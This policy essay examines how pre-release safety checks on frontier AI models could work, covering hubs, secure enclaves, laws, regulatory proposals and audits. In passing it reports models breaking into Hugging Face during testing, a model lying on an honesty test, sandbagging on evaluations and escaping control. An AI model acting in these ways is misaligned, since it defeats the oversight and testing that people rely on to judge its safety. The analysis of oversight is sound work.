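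Luck matters even more when a result decides whether a model can be released. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing. If A submits it ten times, it has a 65% chance of passing at least once, and with 27 attempts the chance is 94%. The hub can't prevent this just by rejecting any hash that has already failed, because A could change one number in the weights and get a new hash.

Singh and colleagues recommend that LMArena permanently publish every score and limit how many private versions each developer can test at once, perhaps to three. A hub can borrow both ideas. It should register each submission before the test starts, so that A can't withdraw when the early results look bad. If the hub accepts several testers, they should share a log. Otherwise, A could fail with one tester and try another without disclosing the failure.

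The hub could also require a model that replaces a failed one to pass two new tests in a row. The unsafe model would then have a 1% chance of passing per attempt, or just under 10% over ten attempts. A safe model that passes a single test 95% of the time would still pass both about 90% of the time. None of this should apply to tests that A runs on its own machines before submitting, since the hub wants A to find and repair problems early.

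### Updates and emergencies

If every new hash needed a full check, correcting a spelling mistake in a configuration file would take three weeks. Developers would put off small improvements, including safety improvements. The hub therefore needs retest triggers, which are rules about which changes require a new test.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger. A developer would have to repeat the full evaluation if an update made the model much more capable, significantly changed what it refuses, or gave it a new dangerous ability. The developer would have to update the documentation if the model's behaviour drifted measurably on a large set of prompts. It would also have to disclose, within a fixed period, any change to something around the model, such as a filter or the system that routes requests.

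Disclosure seems too weak when the change affects a safeguard that the model needed in order to pass. If A removes a filter named in the attestation, the hub should require a retest before the change takes effect. Most other changes could go ahead after a short automated test for new abilities or unexpected behaviour. Google's update to Deep Think raised its test scores so much that it would probably have triggered a full evaluation under any sensible threshold.

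The hub should compare each update with the last version that went through the full check, rather than with the previous update. Suppose a retest is required when a model's refusal rate for dangerous requests falls by more than three percentage points. If the hub compared each update with the one before, ten updates that each lowered the rate by one point would never trigger a retest. Abraham and Bucknall also warn that developers may tune their models to the prompts in the automated test, and suggest changing those prompts regularly. An unchanged model needs an occasional retest too, because people keep finding new ways to misuse it.

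Waiting for a test is sometimes more dangerous than releasing an untested repair, for example when attackers are already exploiting a flaw in A's model and the wait is three weeks. Often A can go back to the last version that passed, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and needs no exception. If every approved version has the flaw, the hub needs a way to let the repair through before it is tested, but A shouldn't be able to use that exception just because a launch is running late.

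A named person who doesn't work for the developer should approve each exception and give a reason in the public log. The exception should cover a single hash and have an expiry date, after which the hub withdraws the model unless it has passed the check. Renewing an exception should be harder than getting the first one, or a temporary exception could easily become permanent. The total number of exceptions also matters, because a check is close to optional if the hub grants exceptions for a third of its releases.

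Expiry dates on emergency exceptions work for models on a server but do very little for downloadable weights, since nobody can recall the copies. A hub should probably refuse emergency exceptions for downloadable weights and take down the faulty version while the tester examines the repair.

### Secret weights and secret tests

Developers rarely want to hand over the weights of their best models. Testers are similarly reluctant to share their questions, because a developer might train on them, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence of such training in about half of 31 models.

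A secure enclave can protect both the developer's model and the tester's questions. It is a part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip uses a key built in by the manufacturer to sign a hash of the software running inside the enclave. The developer and the tester each verify that hash, then send in the model and the questions in encrypted form, and the enclave releases only the result.

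Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that publishes a signed result together with the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. In their design, each time a user connects after release, an enclave loads the model, compares its hash with the published one and stops if they differ. This check fails closed, so it would prevent model substitution in any service that adopted it.

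The prototype was slow and expensive because it ran on ordinary processors. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 for the same model on a graphics processor without an enclave. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into memory, which made it somewhat less accurate. Graphics processors with built-in protection are much cheaper to use. Cai and colleagues ran a small model on one, and it lost less than 3% of its speed with 64 simultaneous requests.

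In November 2026 Trask and colleagues reported the first use of this method to test one organisation's closed model with another's secret questions. They tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, controlled the encryption of the questions and judged the answers. Trask and colleagues reported that the method needed less than 5% more computing. The legal agreements and code reviews were a bigger obstacle.

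AVERI still had to trust Google a good deal. Each side should be able to inspect the other's code, or at least confirm that the hidden parts can't send data out of the enclave. Some of Google's code was proprietary and too difficult to replace, so AVERI accepted it without that assurance. Google also owned the cloud, and its services signed and verified the enclave's report. The pilot shows that the method can work with a commercial model, but a sceptical regulator would want more independence from the company under test.

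Someone with physical access to the machine may also be able to break into an enclave. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes an attack that takes three minutes and requires a small, cheap piece of hardware and control of the operating system. A developer that tests a model on its own machines has both kinds of access. It would be safer to put the enclave in a data centre that neither the developer nor the tester controls.

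Customers can't yet count on this protection in everyday use. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that the main model services of Google and Amazon didn't let customers verify that an answer came from a particular model in an enclave. It estimates that companies could adapt their existing technology to meet a legal requirement within two to three years.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need to trust a chipmaker. The developer runs the model and produces a mathematical proof that a model with a particular fingerprint gave a particular answer, without revealing the weights. Anyone can verify the proof in seconds, but producing it takes a lot of computing. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports a system that took about 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed one long prompt. At that rate, proofs for 1,000 prompts would occupy a graphics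 processor for more than nine days, not counting the model's answers. A newer system in the paper's comparison handles 53 tokens a second with a 31-billion-parameter model, so computing time may soon matter much less.

The developer has to see a question to run the model on it, so this kind of proof can keep the weights secret but not the test questions. It is more useful after release, for proving to customers that they are getting the model that passed.

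### When a hub can enforce the check alone

A can avoid all of this by leaving the hub and releasing its model elsewhere, but it would lose some customers who only use the hub. Let d be the share of revenue A loses by leaving.

If B stays and takes the check, A earns $45m by staying too. If A leaves, it releases first and makes $70m × (1 − d) in sales, minus the $10m expected loss from skipping the check. A earns more by staying when d is above about 21%.

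If B has already left, A earns $25m by staying, because B releases first. If A also leaves, it earns $50m × (1 − d) − $10m. Staying is now better only when d is above 30%.

| Revenue lost by leaving, d | What A and B do |
|---|---|
| Below 21% | Both leave |
| 21% to 30% | Both stay or both leave, depending on what each expects |
| Above 30% | Both stay |

In the middle range, each developer prefers to do what the other does. At d = 25%, each earns $45m if both stay and $27.5m if both leave. A does better by staying if it thinks B is more likely than not to stay. The hub can make developers more likely to stay by announcing the rule early, applying it to everyone on the same date, and getting its largest developers to commit publicly. One prominent departure could make others more likely to leave.

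These figures assume that the customers A loses by leaving don't buy from B instead. If those customers all moved to a rival that had stayed on the hub, a developer whose rival had left would stay whenever d was above 12.5%. The hub would keep one of the two developers if d was between 12.5% and 21%.

A faster check gives developers much less reason to leave the hub. If a shorter delay cut the first mover's sales from $70m to $60m, the original thresholds of 21% and 30% would fall to about 8% and 10%. With no delay at all, both developers would stay whatever the value of d. The hub could also persuade other hubs to adopt the same rule, which would leave developers with fewer alternatives.

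In practice, d is probably smallest for large developers, which already sell through several clouds, so a hub acting alone may have the least power over the companies with the most capable models. A compulsory check also puts the hub's own income at risk, so a hub that can't tell whether d is 15% or 35% may decide against one.

### A compulsory check can still be weak

Apple has far more power over developers than most hubs, because anyone who wants to sell Mac software needs it to run on Apple's operating system. In 2019 Apple introduced notarisation. A developer submits a program, and Apple scans it automatically for malicious code and approves it if the scan finds nothing. By February 2020 this was compulsory even for programs from outside Apple's store, according to TechRadar's *Apple unwittingly authorized this common Mac malware*. Macs blocked unapproved programs by default, and Objective-See,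 a Mac security site, noted that the warning message had no option to run them.

That August, the researchers Peter Dantini and Patrick Wardle found that Apple had notarised Shlayer, a common type of Mac malware, disguised as an Adobe Flash installer. MacRumors' *Apple's Notarization Process Repeatedly Approved Malware for Mac* (2020) reported that this had happened at least twice. Intego, a Mac security company, reported dozens of approved malware samples that month. The malware was largely the same as versions security companies already knew. In SC Media's *Apple notarization process, meant to protect, approved Shlayer malware*, Thomas Reed of Malwarebytes said that Apple had implicitly vouched for the malware.

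Most versions of Shlayer never went through the scan, according to TechNadu's *Apple’s Notarization Apparently Includes Malware Too*. Users could still open an unapproved program through a separate menu, and malware could include instructions for doing so. These reports cover only the malware that got through, so they don't show how much the scan stopped. Still, Apple had made attackers submit their programs or persuade users to bypass the block, which is harder than buying a certificate.

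A check on AI models could have similar results. Suppose developers plan to release 100 dangerous models, and a test catches 40% of those it examines. If developers submit 30 voluntarily, the test catches 12. Making the test compulsory raises that to 40, but the other 60 would reach the public with the hub's approval. If customers are less careful with approved models, some of the benefit will disappear.

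An attestation can be genuine and still describe a poor test. SecureBio, for example, could have signed one for its hurried examination of Astra. A hub could insist on a longer check, but developers would then have more to gain by leaving. If the extra time raised the first mover's sales from $70m to $80m, the hub could be sure of keeping both A and B only when leaving would cost them more than half their revenue.

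## Laws that require a check before release

A country can make a large developer run a long test, which few hubs can do. Suppose A earns 60% of its revenue in a country whose law requires the test for every model offered to customers there. A can't avoid the test by changing hubs or selling from its own website, and it would lose more by leaving the country than it would gain by skipping the test.

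The EU's AI Act applies when a developer makes a model available on the European market by any route. A law can also bind hosts. For instance, it can ban cloud companies from offering a model without proof that the model underwent the check. This helps with foreign developers, who may ignore the law, because a court can reach the cloud company's offices and money.

Most AI safety laws require developers to test their models and publish some information about the results, but leave the release decision to the developer.

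### The laws already passed

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a report on each new model no later than the day they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500m must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. No official has to approve the report, so a developer could publish a worrying result and release the model the same day. If a developer added a stricter rule to its framework, it would be legally required to follow it, but it can also leave the rule out, or remove it later and publish a reason.

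New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. By July 2026 Illinois had advanced a third measure, SB 315. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, credits it with adding independent verification of key disclosures. Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and the company wants Congress to build on all three measures. Verification can expose a false claim about a test, but it doesn't give the verifier authority over the release.

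The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at a tenth of California's. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027. Many leading developers have also signed a code of practice, in which they promise to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

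These developers do not need the European Commission's permission to release a model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce their duties by demanding documents, evaluating a model itself, and requiring the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The European check is therefore advisory at release but can become blocking later, and the model stays on sale until the Commission acts.

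In China, rules in force since August 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, after the government had cleared it and several rivals. The rules do not count an official's silence as approval, so a service whose review runs late has to wait.

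Many services have passed China's check. The authorities had registered 302 by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. A 2024 technical standard describes the kind of test involved. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

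China's experience is good evidence that competing developers will wait for a compulsory check when every public launch in the country needs one, but weak evidence that such a check prevents disasters. The standard mostly covers what a chatbot says, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", rather than whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The published lists also name only the services that passed, so outsiders can't tell how many the authorities rejected.

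### Two proposals from June 2026

In June 2026 two American developers published plans for a national law, eight days apart. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes requiring a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has the staff and equipment to do it. CAISI would test the model's capabilities and safeguards, then recommend changes. The developer, not CAISI, would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

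This would be an advisory check covering the whole American market, and it would solve part of the problem facing A and B. Both would have to take the evaluation, so neither could get a three-week lead by skipping it, but they could still gain by ignoring the result. If CAISI finds a serious flaw in A's model and none in B's, A gets $50m in sales by releasing anyway. If A stops to repair the model, B releases first and A gets $30m. A does better by ignoring the flaw unless it expects to lose more than $20m as a result, which is twice the expected loss from skipping the check in the original example. Publishing the finding might well raise A's expected loss above $20m, since customers and courts could read it, but the plan depends on that happening.

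Anthropic (2026) proposed a government agency with power over releases. Under its Advanced AI Framework, developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would review it. The agency could act in any of four situations:

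- the developer hasn't completed or published the required reports or evaluation;
- the evaluator wasn't qualified or independent enough;
- the evaluator didn't get enough time or access;
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. The third situation would cover a hurried test like the one SecureBio ran on Astra.

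Under OpenAI's plan, therefore, an outsider tests the model before release, but nobody has the power to act on the result. Anthropic's framework gives an agency that power but requires regular outside reviews rather than one before each launch, so a developer could release a new model with its own test results and have an outsider examine it months later. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the release of unsafe models "should be blocked or reversed". Under the framework, reversing a release looks more likely than blocking it. The framework describes these powers as options and says that governments could begin with something lighter.

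Anthropic's later proposal is narrower. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the company has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1bn in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. By this description, a missing evaluation, which was the first violation on the company's list in June, would no longer be enough to keep a model off the market.

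### When the reviewer misses the deadline

OpenAI's plan includes deemed approval. If CAISI doesn't finish its check within a period set by law, the developer may release the model without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that this would make the requirement weakest when CAISI is most overloaded.

Suppose CAISI can evaluate two models a month and has 30 days for each. If six developers submit models at once, CAISI finishes two and the other four are released without evaluation. A developer that feared a bad result could choose to submit in a busy month, or answer CAISI's questions slowly. OpenAI's proposal would excuse developers from waiting when CAISI is short of staff or hardware or faces "other constraints", and it makes no exception for delays that the developer caused.

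If CAISI instead held every model until it had finished, the last two would wait three months, even if all six were safe. Khan suggests matching CAISI's funding to its workload, or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. An extension seems the better default, provided that time CAISI spends waiting for the developer doesn't count towards the limit. Funding matters either way, and a draft bill from June implied about $100m a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget. Khan expects CAISI to be shorter of expert staff and classified computing facilities than of ordinary computing power.

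Deemed approval does less damage in OpenAI's plan than it would in a regime that could block releases, because CAISI couldn't have stopped those four releases anyway. The public would lose the warning, and the developers wouldn't have to answer it. In a regime like China's, the same clause would let a developer release a model that officials would have refused, if they missed the deadline.

Khan's larger criticism is that an evaluator that can't withhold permission isn't really a gate. Khan thinks publicity beforehand and liability afterwards could work for most harms. They are weakest against catastrophes, which a lawsuit can't undo.

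There are reasonable arguments against giving one institution a veto. OpenAI argues that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise rather than a "single institutional gatekeeper". Khan accepts that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim, and points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control. If CAISI had a veto and its test for loss of control were poor, the same mistake would affect every model in the country.

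A law can require several evaluators and still let them block a release. Suppose three evaluators each catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fail 10% of safe ones, and a model is blocked only if at least two fail it. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch about 90% of dangerous models and wrongly block about 3% of safe ones. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because real evaluators share methods and would often make the same mistakes. Anthropic's framework also divides the decision among several parties to some extent, because its agency couldn't act on its own view of a model's risk. It would need a finding from the developer or the evaluator, or a breach of the procedure.

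### A standards body that could refuse a model

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body in his July essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The federal government would oversee the body, which would be modelled on FINRA. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model, including a foreign or open one, would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis doesn't say what would happen if the body didn't finish a review on time.

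The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed or praised the plan within about a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, relays a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal, under which the new regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The White House was reviewing it in July. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) noted that it was unclear at that point which tests the administration wanted or who would pay.

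Hassabis hoped to have the watchdog he called for running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The industry body planned since September would lack the government oversight he wanted. On 2 December, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still listed a self-regulator among the ideas people had suggested.

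Passing a law matters more than setting up an office to run the checks. Thomas argues that an AI version of FINRA would need its own statute to make membership compulsory, give its rules legal force, and let competitors cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law. Without such a statute, a company that expects to fail a safety check can decline to join.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored in July. It places more duties on larger developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report by the time of release and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents within 72 hours. A developer is "large" if, over three years, it took in more than $50m and spent at least $1bn on AI development. Large developers must also publish and follow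 a safety framework, have an outsider audit their compliance every year, and report every three months on risks from models they use internally. A "very large" developer, with over $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in spending over the same period, must have a licensed verification organisation assess whether its precautions are adequate at least every six months.

The bill would let the government block a model only by emergency order, so developers would not have to wait for approval. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", with the same thresholds as Anthropic's draft of 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1bn in damage. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order would last 90 days, renewable only if the Secretary made a new finding. If the government did not renew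 a final order in time, the suspension would end, which would amount to deemed approval at a later stage. Renewing an order every 90 days is manageable in an obvious emergency, but could be difficult if the evidence were disputed and the experts were busy.

Congress had not passed the bill by early December. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. A bill would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed it, an override would need 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)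 also predicts a difficult fight, partly because the president opposes anything that could hold the industry back.

| Regime or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Check before release | Whom it covers | If the reviewer is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Advisory | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500m in revenue | Nobody reviews the model first |
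| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Advisory | Similar to California | Nobody reviews the model first |
| EU AI Act | In force, with enforcement since August | Advisory, but the Commission can restrict a model later | Models above 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission designates | The model stays on sale |
| China's assessment and filing | In force | Blocking | Generative AI services for the public | The service waits |
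| OpenAI | Proposal | Advisory | The most capable models | The developer may release |
| Anthropic, June version | Proposal, since narrowed | Advisory, with possible bans afterwards | Very large developers above 10²⁵ operations | The model can stay out until the agency acts |
| Hassabis | Proposal | Optional, later blocking | Models that reach set benchmark scores | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act | Not passed | Advisory, with emergency orders | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | An emergency order lapses |

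### Open weights and internal models

A check on open weights has to come before release and be able to stop it, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. OpenAI's plan meets only the first condition and Anthropic's only the second, so neither would reliably keep a dangerous open model from spreading. Khan adds that incident reporting also fails, since the developer can't see what people do with the weights.

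The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this. Releasing weights can count as a substantial modification of a model, which requires a new report. An emergency order would cover compressed, retrained and merged versions, and would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acted with the developer. The order might bind a hub that kept distributing the weights for the developer, but probably not a stranger who had already downloaded them.

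Thomas proposes regulating companies that run open models for others. These companies could use only models on a public register, and would have to declare, under penalty, that they hadn't weakened the models' safeguards. If the register listed the hashes of approved models, a cloud company could automatically check whether a model was on it. The rules still wouldn't reach someone running a model at home.

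Checks at release also miss models that a company keeps for itself. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, before a rule about public release would have applied. China's rules exempt companies that develop or use AI without offering it to the public. The EU's AI Act largely excludes models that their developers never put on the market. California requires large developers to send officials regular summaries of the risks from internal use, so officials at least learn about those risks.

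Several of the American proposals go further on internal models than on public releases. OpenAI wants certified outsiders to examine highly capable internal models periodically. Anthropic's risk reports would cover internal models substantially riskier than the ones customers can use. Under the FRONTIER Act, verification organisations would assess internal use, and the Secretary could suspend it. Thomas would require internal models to pass safety tests before staff could use them. Only this last proposal would work as a blocking check, but somebody would have to define when a half-trained model is in "use".

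### Foreign rivals and developers below the threshold

If American developers must wait for a check but a Chinese rival needn't, the rival gets the head start that A would have gained by skipping the check. TechCentral points out that Hassabis doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese companies submit their models. Thomas would do this by forbidding cloud companies and resellers to offer foreign models without certification.

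Closing the clouds to the unchecked model would leave gaps, but it could remove most of the rival's advantage. Suppose the model's head start wins $20m of sales in a $100m market, taking the same share of every customer's spending. If 80% of the market's sales go to businesses that buy through clouds, closing the clouds to the model would reduce that $20m to $4m. Thomas thinks that businesses account for most use, and accepts that determined individuals will still get around the restriction. In the long run, each country could test its own developers' models and recognise the others' approvals, as Google has suggested, but they would have to trust each other's tests.

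Developers can also avoid a check by falling below a threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, earns $400m a year from AI and spends $600m a year on research. The EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk, but it falls just below the computing threshold in California and in the FRONTIER Act. The model is well above the computing threshold in Anthropic's framework, but the framework would not apply because it covers only companies that earn more than $500m a year from AI or spend more than $1bn on research. Under Hassabis's plan, coverage would depend on the model's benchmark scores.

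Some of these loopholes are easy to close. The FRONTIER Act counts computing power used to improve a model after its original training. It also adds up the revenue and spending of affiliated companies, so splitting a company in two wouldn't help. The EU can designate a model below its threshold if the model is capable enough. Thomas would also let the supervisor designate a company that had plainly arranged its business to avoid the rules.

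Thresholds based on computing power become outdated as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Anthropic acknowledges that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually be needed. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, although they would need to lower them if dangerous models came to require less computing power. Benchmark scores track danger more closely than computing power does, but a developer could train a model to do slightly worse on the benchmarks the law uses. A law could set limits on both and cover any model that exceeds either one.

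### Small companies and captured regulators

Any threshold that spares small companies exempts some developers from the checks, but lowering it to cover them adds to the cost of competing. Khan describes compulsory audits and evaluations as a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it joins the leaders. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain rules that act as an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

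The price of a check is probably a smaller problem than the delay. The $5m check from the example would cost 0.5% of a $1bn annual research budget. The delay could hurt a newcomer more if it had only one product and needed the income, whereas a large company can keep selling its previous model. Deadlines for the checks would help newcomers, and so would free testing for a company's first covered model. Under OpenAI's plan, the law would also specify which updates needed a new evaluation, so that developers could keep improving a model without joining the queue each time.

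Large companies could also shape the test itself. OpenAI proposes that CAISI work with developers on methods for measuring how much AI is speeding up its own development, and rely partly on measurements the developers supply. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law with benchmarks written by industry would in effect let industry set the rules. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulators can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

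Thomas would give independent members a majority on an AI board, similar to that on FINRA's board, which has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. Funding would come from a charge on companies that supply computing power, so that no single developer could threaten to withdraw it. The supervising agency could write a rule itself if the industry's draft was inadequate. Khan raises the simpler possibility that the government could do the assessments directly, since there are only about five frontier developers. This would avoid having developers pay their own assessors. The government would still have to hire people from those companies, so it would need rules on conflicts of interest and on how soon they could go back.

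### Political misuse and legal authority

The objection that officials would abuse a veto became much less hypothetical on 12 June 2026, when the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for anyone who wasn't an American national. The company disabled both models. The order cited national security, but the government hadn't published it when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) appeared. Two days before the order, Anthropic had asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. It complained that the order did not follow principles of fair and fact-based regulation, according to LBC (2026). The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next model. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks.

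Opponents of a veto can fairly cite this as an example of how officials use one. But officials did it through export controls, without any AI safety law. The government can evidently block models even when no such law exists, and developers then have no published standard, deadline or clear route of appeal.

A well-written law could restrict the power as well as grant it. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order, and a developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the provisional order. But the bill has a serious weakness, because a developer couldn't challenge a provisional order in court, except on constitutional grounds, until a final order replaced it. A 45-day suspension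 could ruin A, which stands to lose $20m in sales from a three-week delay, even if the Secretary then dropped the case.

Anthropic's draft bill has the opposite fault, because a judge would have to agree before the government could stop a model. That would protect developers from a vindictive official but delay action in a real emergency. The company's June framework had a sensible compromise that would have let the government act at once against an imminent danger, but ended the restriction after a set period unless a court upheld it.

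The government's existing powers don't go far enough to require a routine check before every release. The June executive order disclaims any authority to create a mandatory licence. A private standards body faces a further difficulty because American courts limit how much regulatory power the government can give to private organisations. Thomas concludes that a government agency would have to approve the body's rules before they could bind anyone. In the meantime, the president could use the Defense Production Act to shield a voluntary body from antitrust claims, and agencies could refuse to buy models that hadn't met its standards. This refusal would matter to a developer with large government contracts, but A could still sell an unchecked model to everyone else.

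A federal law could also weaken the rules that already exist. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state laws on frontier safety, while Anthropic would accept this only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own framework. Khan worries that Congress could displace state laws before the federal system works. This might happen under the FRONTIER Act, because its duties to publish a framework and arrange an audit would begin up to a year after it became law, but its clause displacing state rules has no delayed start. The clause applies to "new substantive obligations", so courts might decide that it doesn't displace SB 53. If they decided that it does, California could lose the power to enforce its framework requirement months before the federal one began.

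## Audits and certificates

When a law requires a developer to test its model and publish the result, somebody still has to check whether the developer tested it properly. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's June framework both give this work to private outsiders. People often use "evaluator", "auditor" and "verifier" interchangeably for these outsiders, but the jobs are quite different.

### Testing, auditing and certifying

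Testing a model means finding out what it does. An audit checks whether the developer did what it claimed and whether its evidence supports its conclusions. A certificate is a formal statement by an authorised body that a model or company meets a standard, and other people may rely on it.

METR (2026), a non-profit research group, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. It had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks to help judge how much the model might speed up AI research. According to the published summary, the work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its own policies, so it was a test rather than an audit.

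In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. The survey had few respondents and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

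METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do that research and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence. The weak survey did little harm this time, but Anthropic might use a similar one for a model that really is dangerous.

A model can also meet its developer's own framework and still behave badly. For example, an auditor who checked only whether xAI had followed its 2025 framework would have had to approve a model that lied 49% of the time on the honesty test.

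Nobody could have issued a meaningful certificate in either case, because the companies had written the thresholds themselves and METR had no authority to declare that a model met an official standard.

### What an audit of one model can miss

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should examine a whole company rather than one of its models. An auditor can be right about the model it examined and still give a misleading picture of the company's risks. The company may have riskier models, such as internal versions with fewer safeguards. It may change a filter after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of a system that carries out long tasks. The company may also store its weights carelessly even if its public service is well protected.

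In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters for blocking help with biological weapons had not run on its contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. This affected 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Somebody who tested only the public service would have found the filters working. The signed test records that a hub might require have the same limitation, because each describes one model in one configuration.

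Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine records of how a company uses its computing hardware. If a large amount of computing is unexplained, the company might be training or using a model it hasn't mentioned, or it might keep poor records, which an auditor would also want to know.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much others can rely on an audit.

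| Level | Duration | Access and evidence | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on and off; the model's written reasoning; some internal documents; written statements from the company | Whether one system seems to match the company's claims, assuming the company's information is honest |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training and testing logs; computing records; unredacted safety documents; past incidents; interviews across several departments | Whether the company's wider practices match its claims, though deliberate deception could still go unnoticed |
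| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to the model's internal workings; extensive continuous monitoring; authority to examine any area of concern | What risks the company as a whole poses, with a much better chance of finding subtle errors and deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and management | What risks the company poses, with significant deception ruled out, to a standard that could support a treaty |

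At AAL-1, auditors mostly run their own private tests and read what the company gives them. At AAL-2, they also repeat some of the company's tests to find out whether it ran them as described. They look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and use statistical signatures to check that the model they examined is the one customers are using.

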